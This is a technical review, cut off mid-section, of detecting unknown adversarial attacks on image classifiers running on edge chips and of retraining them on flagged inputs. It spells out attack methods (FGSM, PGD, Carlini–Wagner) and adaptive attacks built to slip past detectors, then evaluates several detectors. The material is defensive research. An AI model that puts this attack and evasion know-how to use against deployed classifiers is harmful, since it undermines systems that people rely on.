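# Detecting unknown adversarial attacks on edge hardware and retraining deployed networks on them

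## Attacked inputs, edge chips and the cycle of detecting, labelling and retraining

Edge hardware means small computers that process data where it arises, such as in a camera, a wearable or a factory sensor, instead of sending it to a data centre. Many of them now run neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on examples. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) lists privacy, power and delay among the reasons for running the networks there. *Onboard Optimization and Learning* (Pavel, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a cloud service behind a weak connection often takes 200 to 300 milliseconds to answer, about six times as long as a local device.

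An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. Engineers can test a network against known attacks before they ship it, but a device may spend years in the field and encounter unknown ones. One proposed solution is a cycle in which a detector on the device flags suspicious inputs, a person or program identifies and labels them, and the network's makers retrain it on the labelled inputs.

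### One picture through the cycle

Ellis (2026), in *On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller*, built a small image-classifying camera on a board that costs 15 to 40 dollars. The camera shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and a network with 20,595 weights classifies it as a blank page, a cup or a pen. Each classification takes 159 milliseconds. The board draws 0.40 to 0.50 watts while classifying, so a 10 watt-hour battery would run it for about a day.

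This camera has no detector and met no attacks, but it is simple enough to imagine with both. Suppose someone puts a patterned sticker on a cup and the network classifies the cup as a pen. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes a similar attack, in which black and white stickers made a road-sign classifier misclassify signs. A detector running beside the network would give the picture a suspicion score and flag it if the score passed a threshold. Low confidence alone would make a poor score here, because in Ellis's sample log the network's confidence in everyday classifications is only 55 and 59 percent.

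The camera then saves the flagged picture to its memory card or sends it over WiFi. Somebody has to label it as a cup, which is easy for one picture but much harder for thousands. Retraining, on the board or on a larger computer, starts from the old weights and produces a file of new ones. The same sticker can fool the camera again until the next start-up, when Ellis's firmware loads that file instead of the weights built into the program.

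### How an attacker finds the change to make

A network's loss, L(θ, x, y), measures how wrong its output is for an input x with correct label y, given weights θ. Training lowers the loss by adjusting θ. An attacker leaves θ alone and raises the loss by adjusting x. The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for every number in the input, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, moves every number by the same amount in the harmful direction:

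x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to an input. A budget is only meaningful together with a norm, which measures the size of the change. FGSM uses the L∞ norm, the largest change to any single number in the input. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, and the L0 norm is how many numbers changed.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain that tiny changes to an input can have a large effect on a network because they add up. The three-class camera feeds its network 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 numbers between 0 and 1. One brightness step in an ordinary digital picture is 1/255, and no viewer would notice if every number shifted by one step. But if a single unit took a weighted sum of all the numbers, with weights of average size m, shifting each by one step in the worst direction would move the sum by 12,288 × m/255,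 or about 48m. This is the same effect as switching 48 typical inputs from black to full brightness.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move in smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The projection Π brings the picture back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it. PGD takes more computation than FGSM and usually finds stronger attacks. The Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), looks for the smallest change that causes the error. It minimises the size of the change plus a penalty that stays high until the network gets the answer wrong. In *AdvScan*, Paul and Zuzak (2026) used all three attacks against networks on real microcontrollers.

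### What the attacker knows

All of these formulas need the gradient, and computing it exactly requires the network's weights. NIST therefore classifies attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the training data. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between; for example, they may know the network's architecture but not its weights. Black-box attackers can still estimate what they need from repeated queries, typically fewer than 1,000 with recent methods, or they can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the resulting inputs against the original.

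Edge deployment also tends to give black-box attackers white-box access, because anyone can buy the device and open it. Isakov and colleagues describe an attacker who records the model as it travels from memory to the chip. Ellis's camera stores its weights as plain numbers on a removable card, which makes them even easier to obtain. The defender may know less about the network than the attacker does. In Paul and Zuzak's scenario, a vendor sells the network as a sealed program that the customer must protect but cannot inspect, while an attacker working with the vendor can inspect it.

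### Three meanings of "unknown"

An attack is unknown if nobody used examples of it to build or tune the detector or the network. This definition covers three situations of very different difficulty.

The mildest kind of unknown attack is a new algorithm for a familiar kind of perturbation. An algorithm with the same L∞ budget as PGD searches the same set of images, so it may not find much that PGD missed. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that it reached similar losses. They conjectured that a network trained to resist PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients alone. The conjecture doesn't cover detectors, which rely on traces of an attack, and two algorithms with the same budget may leave different traces.

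A new kind of perturbation is harder to defend against. FGSM changes the brightness of each pixel in place, whereas the StAdv attack slightly shifts the contents of the picture. Another attack, ReColor, shifts the colours. A defence built around small brightness changes is not guaranteed to work against StAdv or ReColor.

An attacker who knows about the detector can mount an adaptive attack. This may use plain PGD, which the defender has seen many times, but optimise for both a wrong answer from the network and a low score from the detector. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) separates attackers who are unaware of the detector, attackers who know its design but lack the trained copy, and attackers who also know its parameters. A claim to catch unseen attacks is hard to judge without knowing which of these attackers the detector was tested against. Paul and Zuzak, for example,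 ask that a detector recognise "previously unseen attack algorithms", which, taken literally, does not require it to catch attacks from someone who has studied the detector.

### Strange inputs, hostile inputs and the detector's errors

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one unlike the training data, whether or not anyone intended it. For the three-class camera, almost everything is OOD, including a hand, a cat or a smear on the lens, and the network will still assign each of these to one of its three classes. Because such inputs can occur without an attacker, detecting unusual inputs is not the same as detecting attacks.

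An adversarial example can look perfectly normal. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image network, with a perturbation of ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. A detector that measures how far an image lies from the training images would register almost no change. The network can also give a wrong answer with high confidence. With a larger perturbation, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

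Every detector misses some attacks and flags some ordinary inputs. The detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. Suppose three attacked pictures have suspicion scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four ordinary ones have scores of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector flags two of the three attacks and no ordinary pictures, for a detection rate of 67% and a false-positive rate of zero. With a threshold of 0.35, it flags every attack but also one of the four ordinary pictures. The AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random ordinary input. Here the attack scores higher in 11 of the 12 pairs of an attack and an ordinary picture, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

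None of these figures accounts for how rare attacks are. The three-class camera processes 10,000 pictures in about 26 minutes. If ten of them are attacks, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will flag nine attacks and about 100 ordinary pictures, so only about one in twelve flagged pictures is an attack. The share of attacks among flagged inputs can be lower in practice. NIST cites a commercial phishing-page detector that passed its uncertain cases to human analysts. Researchers identified 100 of 4,600 such cases, about 2%, as adversarial. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred their images, without computing gradients.

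### What the chips can hold

A microcontroller is a complete computer on one chip. *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025) gives typical speeds in the tens of megahertz and memory of tens to a few hundred kilobytes. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits can be rewired after manufacture, so a designer can give a network's arithmetic dedicated circuits. An edge accelerator adds circuits built for the multiplications that take up most of a network's running time. The table draws on Ellis; Le, Le and Vo's *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026); and *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* (2026).

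| Device | Memory | Arithmetic | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM32F746 microcontroller | 320 KB working memory, 1 MB storage | one core at 216 MHz, usually 8-bit integers | milliwatts | Le and colleagues |
| ESP32-S3 camera board | 512 KB on the chip, 8 MB beside it | 240 MHz, 32-bit floating point | 0.40–0.50 W | Ellis |
| iCE40 UltraPlus, a small FPGA | 1.1 megabits, about 140 KB | networks with one-bit values | under 1 mW | *Performance Analysis of Edge and In-Sensor AI Processors* |
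| Jetson Nano accelerator board | 4 GB | 472 billion floating-point operations a second | 5–25 W class | Le and colleagues |

The "milliwatts" in the first row describes the whole class of chip, and a working camera board can draw a hundred times as much, as the second row shows. Memory is usually the tighter limit. MobileNetV2, an image network designed for phones, needs 1.7 MB of working memory even after compression to 8-bit integers, over five times what the STM32F746 has. Accelerators mainly help with arithmetic. Google's Coral chip performs four trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, but *TrainDeeploy* (2026) notes that training generally needs floating-point numbers to keep its small corrections stable.

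Training also needs more memory than inference. A layer multiplies its input X by its weights W to produce Y = WX, and during inference the chip can discard X as soon as it has Y. Training adds a backward pass, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers. If Δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to Y, the chip must compute WᵀΔ to pass the error to the previous layer and ΔXᵀ to correct the current layer's weights. These are two extra multiplications for each one in inference, and the second needs X, so the chip has to keep every layer's input until the backward pass reaches that layer.

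Ellis's camera uses about 235 KB for inference and 750 KB for training. Its weights take up roughly 82 KB. For each weight, training also stores a gradient and two running averages that the optimiser uses to set its step sizes. These add another 247 KB, not counting the error signals for the layers. The chip's fast internal memory would be enough for inference but not for training. *On-Device Training Under 256KB Memory* (2022) trained a network in 256 KB by skipping the gradients of less important layers, but it used ordinary data rather than inputs chosen to exploit the layers it didn't update.

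### Adversarial training and its limits

The standard way to harden a network is adversarial training: training on attacked inputs with their correct labels, usually with new attacks at every step. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of perturbations the attacker may use, for example every δ within an L∞ budget, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues also found that networks need considerably more capacity to resist strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, which is a problem for a chip that can barely hold a network large enough for ordinary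 images.

Random noise is a poor substitute for adversarial examples in training. Goodfellow and colleagues cut a network's error on FGSM attacks from 89.4% to 17.9% with adversarial training. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or more.

If the inner maximum is small, no perturbation in S can do much harm. The formula gives no guarantee about perturbations outside S, so one round of training before deployment is not enough. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, against attacks with an L2 budget. It classified 69.7% of images correctly under those attacks, but only 2.08% under StAdv, an attack not used in its training. Also penalising large shifts in the network's outputs during this first round raised accuracy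 under StAdv to 48.23%. However, the network still classified only 31.27% of images correctly under the worst of four attack types, and it was far too large for a microcontroller.

Dai and colleagues conclude that defenders should plan for updates. Under their target, the network may perform worse against a newly discovered attack for a fixed grace period, after which it has to meet the same standard as for older attacks. However, their defender learns the attack itself and can run it to make as many new examples as training requires. A camera in the field collects only a labelled attack set, which is a stock of attacked pictures with correct labels. Each picture targets the version of the network in use at the time, and the set includes no record of the algorithm that made the pictures.

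## Detection from the network's activations and outputs

The detector that adds the least computation and hardware to a device like the three-class camera uses numbers that the network has already computed. To classify an input, the network computes activations, which are the values that each layer passes to the next, and then a score for each class. A detector can compare these numbers with the ones that ordinary inputs produce. In the simplest designs, the network runs only once and the device needs no extra sensor.

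### Confidence, margin and entropy

The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score for each class, the logit. The softmax function converts the logits z₁, …, z_K of K classes into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities, and the margin is the gap between the largest and the second largest. Entropy, −Σ p_c ln p_c, is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. If the camera's logits for a cup, a pen and a blank page are 2, 1 and 0.1, the probabilities are 66, 24 and 10 percent. The confidence is then 0.66, the margin 0.42 and the entropy 0.85 out of a maximum of 1.10. A detector would flag inputs with low confidence, a small margin or high entropy.

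Because of the exponential, small changes in the logits have large effects on confidence. If the cup's logit rises from 2 to 4, the confidence rises from 66 to 93 percent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91 percent. Real digits still usually scored higher than noise, with an AUC of 0.90. For a CIFAR-10 network shown photographs of unrelated scenes, the AUC was 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried a score equivalent to entropy, and its results were close to those of confidence.

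Those tests used OOD inputs and no attacks. An attack changes the outputs from which confidence is computed. PGD keeps raising the loss after the network's answer has changed, so the probability of the wrong class keeps rising. DeepFool, another gradient-based attack, searches for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class, and just across that boundary two classes have nearly equal probabilities. Confidence should therefore detect some DeepFool images and miss PGD images. Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, found this pattern on CIFAR-10, where the AUC was 0.87 for DeepFool and 0.44 for PGD. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the AUC for PGD was 0.04, which means that a random PGD image had higher confidence than a random ordinary image about 96 percent of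 the time.

A defender could reverse the detector to flag inputs with unusually high confidence. It would then do worse than chance on DeepFool, and an attacker could evade it by stopping PGD a few steps earlier.

### Distance from the class averages

The activations just before the last layer carry more information than the probabilities. For an input x, let f(x) be the list of these activations, its features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured how far f(x) lies from the average features of each class. From N training images, of which N_c belong to class c, they computed the class means and one covariance matrix:

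μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ f(xᵢ), summed over the images of class c

Σ̂ = (1/N) Σ_c Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ_c)(f(xᵢ) − μ_c)ᵀ

The suspicion score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The inverse covariance matrix scales each deviation relative to the feature's normal spread. If two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 within each class, a shift of 5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first feature and 25 in the second. Straight-line distance would treat the two shifts alike. The matrix also accounts for correlations, so a pair of values can be suspicious together even if each is common on its own.

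*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that all classes share one covariance matrix because there are usually too few examples per class to estimate a separate one for each. Lee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. If the features of every class follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, the resulting class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. A network trained with softmax might therefore have features of roughly this shape, though nothing guarantees it.

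Their full detector also combines distances from several layers, using weights that a small classifier learns from sample anomalies, and nudges each input towards the nearest class before measuring its distance. On CIFAR-10, with thresholds set to flag 5 percent of ordinary images, thresholding confidence detected 32.5 percent of images from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Distance at the last layer alone detected 54.5 percent, and the full detector 96.4 percent. The full detector also caught 95.8 percent of C&W attacks at the same false-positive rate. When tuned on FGSM alone, it still worked on C&W, DeepFool and iterated FGSM, which were unknown attacks in the mildest sense.

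Those additions are awkward on a small chip. The nudge uses a gradient, so it needs a backward pass for every layer that the detector scores. The matrix also grows with the square of the number of features. With 512 features it has 262,144 entries, or about 1 MB as 32-bit numbers, which would fill the storage of the STM32F746 microcontroller. The matrix is symmetric, so storing half of it would be enough, but the chip would also have to hold the network.

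### How the standard OOD detectors fare on attacks

Researchers have proposed many other scores that work with an already trained network. Lorenz and colleagues tested 16 of them on adversarial examples, using networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. They attacked only the classifier, not the detectors. PGD and FGSM had a perturbation budget of 8/255 on the small images and 4/255 on ImageNet. Masked PGD, which changes a single patch of the picture without any budget, was the attack most like a sticker.

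The table gives the AUC of five scores for a ResNet-50, a standard large image network, on ImageNet. The energy score is based on the sum of exponentials in the softmax formula. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the closest stored training features. Relative Mahalanobis distance is the Mahalanobis distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together.

| Score | PGD | FGSM | DeepFool | Masked PGD |
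|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.90 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Lorenz and colleagues judged all 16 detectors inadequate and credited only the two Mahalanobis variants with partial detection. Even those two are erratic. Plain Mahalanobis distance separates PGD almost perfectly here and is no better than guessing on FGSM and DeepFool. On CIFAR-10 its AUC for PGD falls to 0.84, and a threshold that flags 5 percent of ordinary images lets 48 percent of the PGD images through. For masked PGD on CIFAR-10, none of the 16 exceeds 0.76. (The published results for two other combinations of network and dataset are identical to the last digit, which suggests a copying error in one of them.)

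So a good record on OOD inputs, which the newer scores were designed to detect, says little about attacks.

### Following the path through the network

A network may classify both an attacked image of a cup and an ordinary image of a pen as "pen", but different units may have produced that answer. *Ptolemy* (Gan, Qiu and colleagues, 2020) builds a detector on this idea. It starts from the output unit of the predicted class. A unit's value is a sum of terms, one for each of its inputs. Ptolemy ranks these terms and marks as important the fewest inputs whose terms add up to at least a chosen share θ of the total. In one example, the unit's value is 0.46 and θ is 0.6, so the terms must reach 0.276, and two inputs that together contribute 0.3 are enough. Ptolemy then repeats this step for each important unit, layer by layer, back to the input.

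The result is an activation path, a string of bits with a 1 for every important unit. Before deployment, the designers compute the paths of correctly classified training images and merge those of each class into a class path, where a bit is 1 if it is 1 for any of the images. The class path grows little after about 100 images. In AlexNet, an early image network with eight layers, the class paths of ten random ImageNet classes overlapped by 36 percent on average. In an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are more alike, they overlapped by 61 percent.

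At runtime, Ptolemy extracts the path of the new input and measures its overlap with the class path of the predicted class. It then uses 100 small decision trees to determine whether to flag the input. The most accurate version reached an average AUC of 0.94 across five attacks, including FGSM, C&W and DeepFool. Decision trees normally learn from examples of both attacked and ordinary inputs, so this result is weak evidence of how well Ptolemy would detect attacks absent from its training data. Gan and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that imitated the activations of an ordinary image, and it was harder to detect.

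Ranking terms takes a lot of computation and memory. In software, the basic method added overhead equal to 15 times inference on AlexNet and 51 times on a 50-layer ResNet. It also had to store every term, which multiplied memory use by 9 to 420. Gan and colleagues therefore designed additions to an accelerator, including sorting circuits and a small memory for the paths, which enlarged the chip by 5.2 percent. With these additions, the most accurate version still took 12.3 times as long as plain inference on AlexNet and 195 times as long on the 18-layer ResNet.

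Two shortcuts reduced the time and energy needed for detection. Comparing each term with a fixed threshold instead of sorting the terms reduced the total time to 1.2 times that of inference on AlexNet. Working forwards instead of backwards lets the chip extract the path of one layer while it computes the next. With both shortcuts, detection added 2.1 percent to the time and 16 percent to the energy on AlexNet, but on the ResNet the total time was still twice that of inference. This fastest version had an AUC on AlexNet 0.03 below that of an earlier path-based detector, which the slow version had beaten by up to 0.02. A third shortcut, following the path through only the last three layers, cut the slow version's time to 1.1 times that of inference with almost no loss of accuracy.

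These figures come from a circuit design and a cycle-by-cycle simulator, because nobody built the chip. The chip would also be far larger than a microcontroller. The simulated accelerator has 1.5 MB of on-chip memory, and the fast version needs another 1.6 MB of external memory for AlexNet.

### Sharper features without attack examples

U-CAN, the detector in *Pulling Back the Curtain* (Mizrahi, Lapid and Sipper, 2025), is trained without attack examples. It leaves the original network unchanged and attaches a small auxiliary block to each of several intermediate layers. Each block compresses its layer's activations into a short list of numbers and scales the list to length one, which places every input on a sphere. The block also learns a centre for each class. Its training loss, ArcFace, penalises points that are not closer to their own class's centre than to the others by a fixed angle.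 This packs ordinary images tightly around their centres, so the small shift caused by an attack should stand out.

U-CAN supplies features, and a separate detector uses them to decide whether an input is an attack. Mizrahi and colleagues paired it with DKNN, which compares an input with its nearest neighbours among stored ordinary images at several layers. They tested nine combinations of network and dataset and reported F1, the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks). At a perturbation budget of 8/255, U-CAN raised DKNN's average F1 from 86.4 to 91.7 percent on PGD, from 80.7 to 86.6 percent on C&W, and from 78.7 to 83.6 percent on AutoAttack, a suite that combines several strong attacks. U-CAN's averages were higher with another detector, DNR, than with DKNN: 95.1 percent on PGD, 88.3 percent on C&W and 85.8 percent on AutoAttack.

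F1 scores can make a detector look better than it is when half the test inputs are attacks. A detector that flags every input then has a detection rate of 100 percent and a precision of 50 percent, for an F1 of 66.7 percent. Many of the weaker methods score within a few tenths of a point of 66.7 percent, which suggests that the test was balanced and that these methods were no more useful than flagging every input. On such a test, a detector with a precision and detection rate of 83.6 percent would wrongly flag about 16 percent of ordinary images.

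Mizrahi and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 for each combination of attack, dataset and network. A defender facing an unknown attack can't do this because they have no examples of it. The researchers did not run U-CAN on edge hardware. Their networks included a 50-layer ResNet with 16 auxiliary blocks, and training the blocks took up to 1,500 passes through the data.

### Uncertainty on a microcontroller

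Training several networks and averaging their probabilities is a well-established way to get more reliable confidence values, because their predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar inputs. A microcontroller rarely has room for several networks, so *QUTE* (Ghanathe and Wilton, 2024) uses one network with several small output heads, each of which makes its own prediction from the same final features.

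Heads that share features tend to learn the same thing, so QUTE makes them differ during training. It attaches temporary exits at intermediate layers, where each exit must classify the input from less processed features. Before every training batch, it copies weights from each exit into the corresponding head at the end of the network, so the heads take on some of the exits' varied behaviour. After training, QUTE removes the exits and averages the heads' probabilities to get the confidence.

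Ghanathe and Wilton ran QUTE on two boards. The larger has 512 KB of working memory and typically draws 285 milliwatts, and the smaller has 64 KB and typically draws 25 milliwatts. On the larger board, QUTE was 47 percent faster than an ensemble of separate networks and 31 percent faster than an ensemble that keeps its intermediate exits. On the smaller board, with networks for CIFAR-10, neither ensemble fit in memory. The ensemble of separate networks exceeded it by 1.9 KB and the other by 270 KB.

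Ghanathe and Wilton tested QUTE on OOD inputs and on images and spoken words with added corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. The confidence of a plain tiny network can be misleading on OOD inputs. A four-layer digit classifier without QUTE gave pictures of clothing higher confidence than correctly classified digits in about 93 percent of comparisons, for an AUC of 0.07. QUTE raised the AUC to 0.84, but on CIFAR-10 it raised it only from 0.88 to 0.91. Ghanathe and Wilton also considered entropy but kept confidence, which gave similar results without extra processing.

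None of the tests reported for QUTE used adversarial examples. Its better-calibrated confidence may help against an attack that stops near a decision boundary, but PGD can raise the confidence averaged across heads just as it raises a single head's. QUTE's method for noticing a fall in accuracy is even less suited to detecting attacks, because it averages confidence over the last 100 classifications, and one attacked picture can change that average by at most one percentage point.

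### TERMon: eight numbers and a range check

Sateesan and Dushku (2026), in *TERMon*, moved the decision into dedicated circuits, which take a fixed time and which faulty or compromised software cannot delay. TERMon reduces each classification to eight numbers:

- the mean and the standard deviation of the input
- the mean activation of the first convolutional layer and its share of zeros
- the largest activation in the first fully connected layer
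- the confidence, margin and entropy of the output

A chip can compute all of these except the output scores by keeping running sums, counts and maxima as the data arrive, without storing a whole layer.

Before deployment, TERMon's designers run ordinary images through the network and group them by predicted class. For each class and each feature, they record a range that contains nearly all the values. If α is the share of ordinary inputs that TERMon may flag and d is the number of features, the range runs from the α/(2d) quantile to the 1 − α/(2d) quantile. With α = 1 percent and d = 8, each end cuts off 0.0625 percent of the values. The designers fitted the ranges on 50,000 images in ten classes, so about the three most extreme images of a class determine each end. At runtime, TERMon flags an input if any feature falls outside the range for the predicted class.

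TERMon does this by encoding each feature once and checking all the classes in parallel, although a chip could also use ordinary comparisons against the right class's limits. Suppose a feature has whole-number values that range from 2 to 5 for cups and from 4 to 8 for pens. The circuit compares the value with four thresholds and writes a 1 for each one the value exceeds and a 0 for each of the others. The thresholds are 1, 3, 5 and 8, because exceeding 1 is the same as reaching 2, and exceeding 3 is the same as reaching 4. A value of 3 gives 1000 and a value of 6 gives 1110. This is called a thermometer code because the ones rise from one end like mercury.

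Each class then has a ternary pattern, whose positions can be 1, 0 or "don't care", written here as *. The pattern for cups is 1\*00 and the pattern for pens is 11\*0. The code 1110 matches the pen pattern but not the cup pattern, so a value of 6 is acceptable if the network answered "pen" and suspicious if it answered "cup". With ten classes, every feature needs 20 thresholds, and the eight codes together form a string F of 160 bits. The chip stores each class pattern as a value V and a mask M, and tests whether

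(F ⊕ V) ∧ M = 0

The operation ⊕ marks the positions where F and V differ, and ∧ M discards the "don't care" positions. The result matched the plain range check in every test, so the encoding itself did not change what was detected. But when Sateesan and Dushku used evenly spaced thresholds instead of the exact ends of the ranges, detection of one serious fault fell from 66.6 percent to 2.0 percent.

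On a PYNQ-Z2, a development board with an FPGA and an ARM processor, the monitor used 3,733 lookup tables (the small configurable units that make up an FPGA's logic), or 7 percent of those available, and no memory blocks or multipliers. It reaches a decision in two clock cycles, or about 15 nanoseconds at its top speed. The design tools estimated its power at 151 milliwatts, including 47 from switching activity. The total is about six times the typical draw of QUTE's smaller board. These figures exclude running the network and computing the eight features, which the ARM processor does in software.

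### What TERMon catches

Sateesan and Dushku tested TERMon on a CIFAR-10 network with about 600,000 weights and an accuracy of 84 percent. The monitor flagged 1.03 percent of ordinary test images. They then attacked 4,000 images with FGSM and ten-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, without using knowledge of the monitor, and counted only the attacks that fooled the network. TERMon flagged 16.1 percent of the successful PGD images (roughly 540 of 3,339) and 1.3 percent of the successful FGSM images, barely above the rate for ordinary images. It also flagged 13.6 percent of the house-number images from SVHN.

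Much of TERMon's result on PGD comes from using separate ranges for each class. With one set of ranges for all classes, the detection rate fell to 4.1 percent. A successful attack changes the predicted class. If the network classifies a picture of a cat as a truck, TERMon compares the picture with the ranges for trucks, and features that are normal for cats may fall outside them. Most attacks still stay within the new class's ranges.

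Sateesan and Dushku tested whether the simple range check explained the poor detection by computing a Mahalanobis distance from the same eight features. This did worse than the range check, detecting 2.5 percent of the PGD images and 4.9 percent of SVHN at a 1 percent false-positive rate. They then added the average activation of every channel in all three convolutional layers, increasing the number of features from 8 to 232, but detection of SVHN rose only to 5.4 percent.

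They attribute this to overlap between the two kinds of image. Some ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures are hard to classify and produce low confidence and high entropy, just as house numbers do. A threshold that flags only 1 percent of ordinary inputs has to be set beyond most of these hard pictures, so it also misses most of the house numbers. Channel averages, which are further summaries of the same kind, did little to separate the two groups.

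Extra features also add noise to a summed distance. If the features were exactly Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance of ordinary inputs would average 8 with eight features, and a threshold of about 20 would flag 1 percent of them. With 232 features, the average would be 232 and the threshold about 285. An anomaly that adds 15 to the squared distance would raise a typical input from 8 to 23 with eight features, which is above the threshold, but from 232 to 247 with 232 features, which is well below it. Sateesan and Dushku saw this effect with heavily faded images. The input's standard deviation alone detected 82.4 percent of them and TERMon's separate range checks detected 76.2 percent, but the eight-feature Mahalanobis distance detected only 27.6 percent.

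The same experiments show that AUC can mislead when a device must keep false alarms rare. Entropy alone separated SVHN from ordinary images with an AUC of 0.84, but detected only 2.8 percent of the SVHN images at a 1 percent false-positive rate. Ptolemy's average AUC of 0.94 and the better values in the table of OOD detectors also don't show how much those detectors would catch at such a low false-positive rate.

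### Why lasting faults are easier to catch

TERMon did much better on damaged weights. Sateesan and Dushku flipped between 1 and 500 random bits in the network's memory, as an attacker with physical access or a hardware fault might. Of 18 damaged networks with 32-bit weights, eight lost almost no accuracy, and TERMon flagged about 1 percent of their classifications, its ordinary rate. The other ten lost at least 49.6 percentage points of accuracy, and TERMon flagged 66.5 to 100 percent of their classifications. The 18 networks come from only three sequences of random flips, so they count as far fewer than 18 independent trials.

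One reason for the difference is size. A flipped bit in the exponent of a weight can make the weight enormous, which drives activations far outside their usual range. An adversarial example has a small budget and needs only to cross a boundary. The other reason is repetition, because a damaged weight affects every classification until someone reloads the network. TERMon takes advantage of this with a second rule, which raises an alarm when it has flagged at least two of the last three inputs. If it flags each input independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in a given window of three is

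P = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

For a healthy network with p = 0.0103, P is about 0.0003. For the least visible harmful fault, with p = 0.665, P is 0.74, and the chance of an alarm within twelve inputs is at least 99 percent. Even weak detection can raise alarms over many windows. A steady stream of house numbers, with p = 0.136, would raise an alarm in about 5 percent of windows, about 160 times as often as ordinary images.

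The two-of-three rule rarely raises an alarm for a single adversarial example. Even if TERMon were certain to flag the example, it would also have to flag one of the two inputs before it or the two after it, which happens about 4 percent of the time when those inputs are ordinary. Detecting the example would usually require raising an alarm on a single flag, and TERMon flags about one in six successful PGD attacks.

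A sticker on a cup falls between these cases, since it may stay in view for hundreds of pictures. But the formula assumes that each picture is flagged independently, and successive pictures of the same cup are nearly identical. If the features of the first picture lie within the ranges for pens, those of the next hundred probably will too.

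## Detection by a small separate model or a second look at the input

Most of the detectors above rely on network activations, which the buyer of a sealed program cannot read. The device can still examine each picture with a small separate model, or run the sealed network again on an altered copy of the picture and compare the two answers.

### A 12 KB detector

*RobustEdge* (Moitra, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2023) presents a detector for a device that sends its pictures over WiFi to a classifier in the cloud. A three-layer network on the device checks each picture before sending and withholds any that look like attacks, which also keeps them out of a later retraining set. The layers have 8, 16 and 32 output channels. With 3-by-3 filters, the network has 5,976 weights, which take up about 12 KB at 16 bits each.

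The detector does not sort pictures into classes. It measures how strongly each layer responds, using the mean magnitude of the layer's outputs Z:

Eᵢ = mean of |Z| over all channels and positions in layer i

Outputs of −2, 0.5, 1 and −0.5, for example, give E = 1. Moitra and colleagues call E "energy", but it is unrelated to electrical energy. Training pushes it towards a low target λₙ for ordinary pictures and a high target λₐ for attacked ones:

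Lᵢ = y(Eᵢ − λₙ)² + (1 − y)(Eᵢ − λₐ)²

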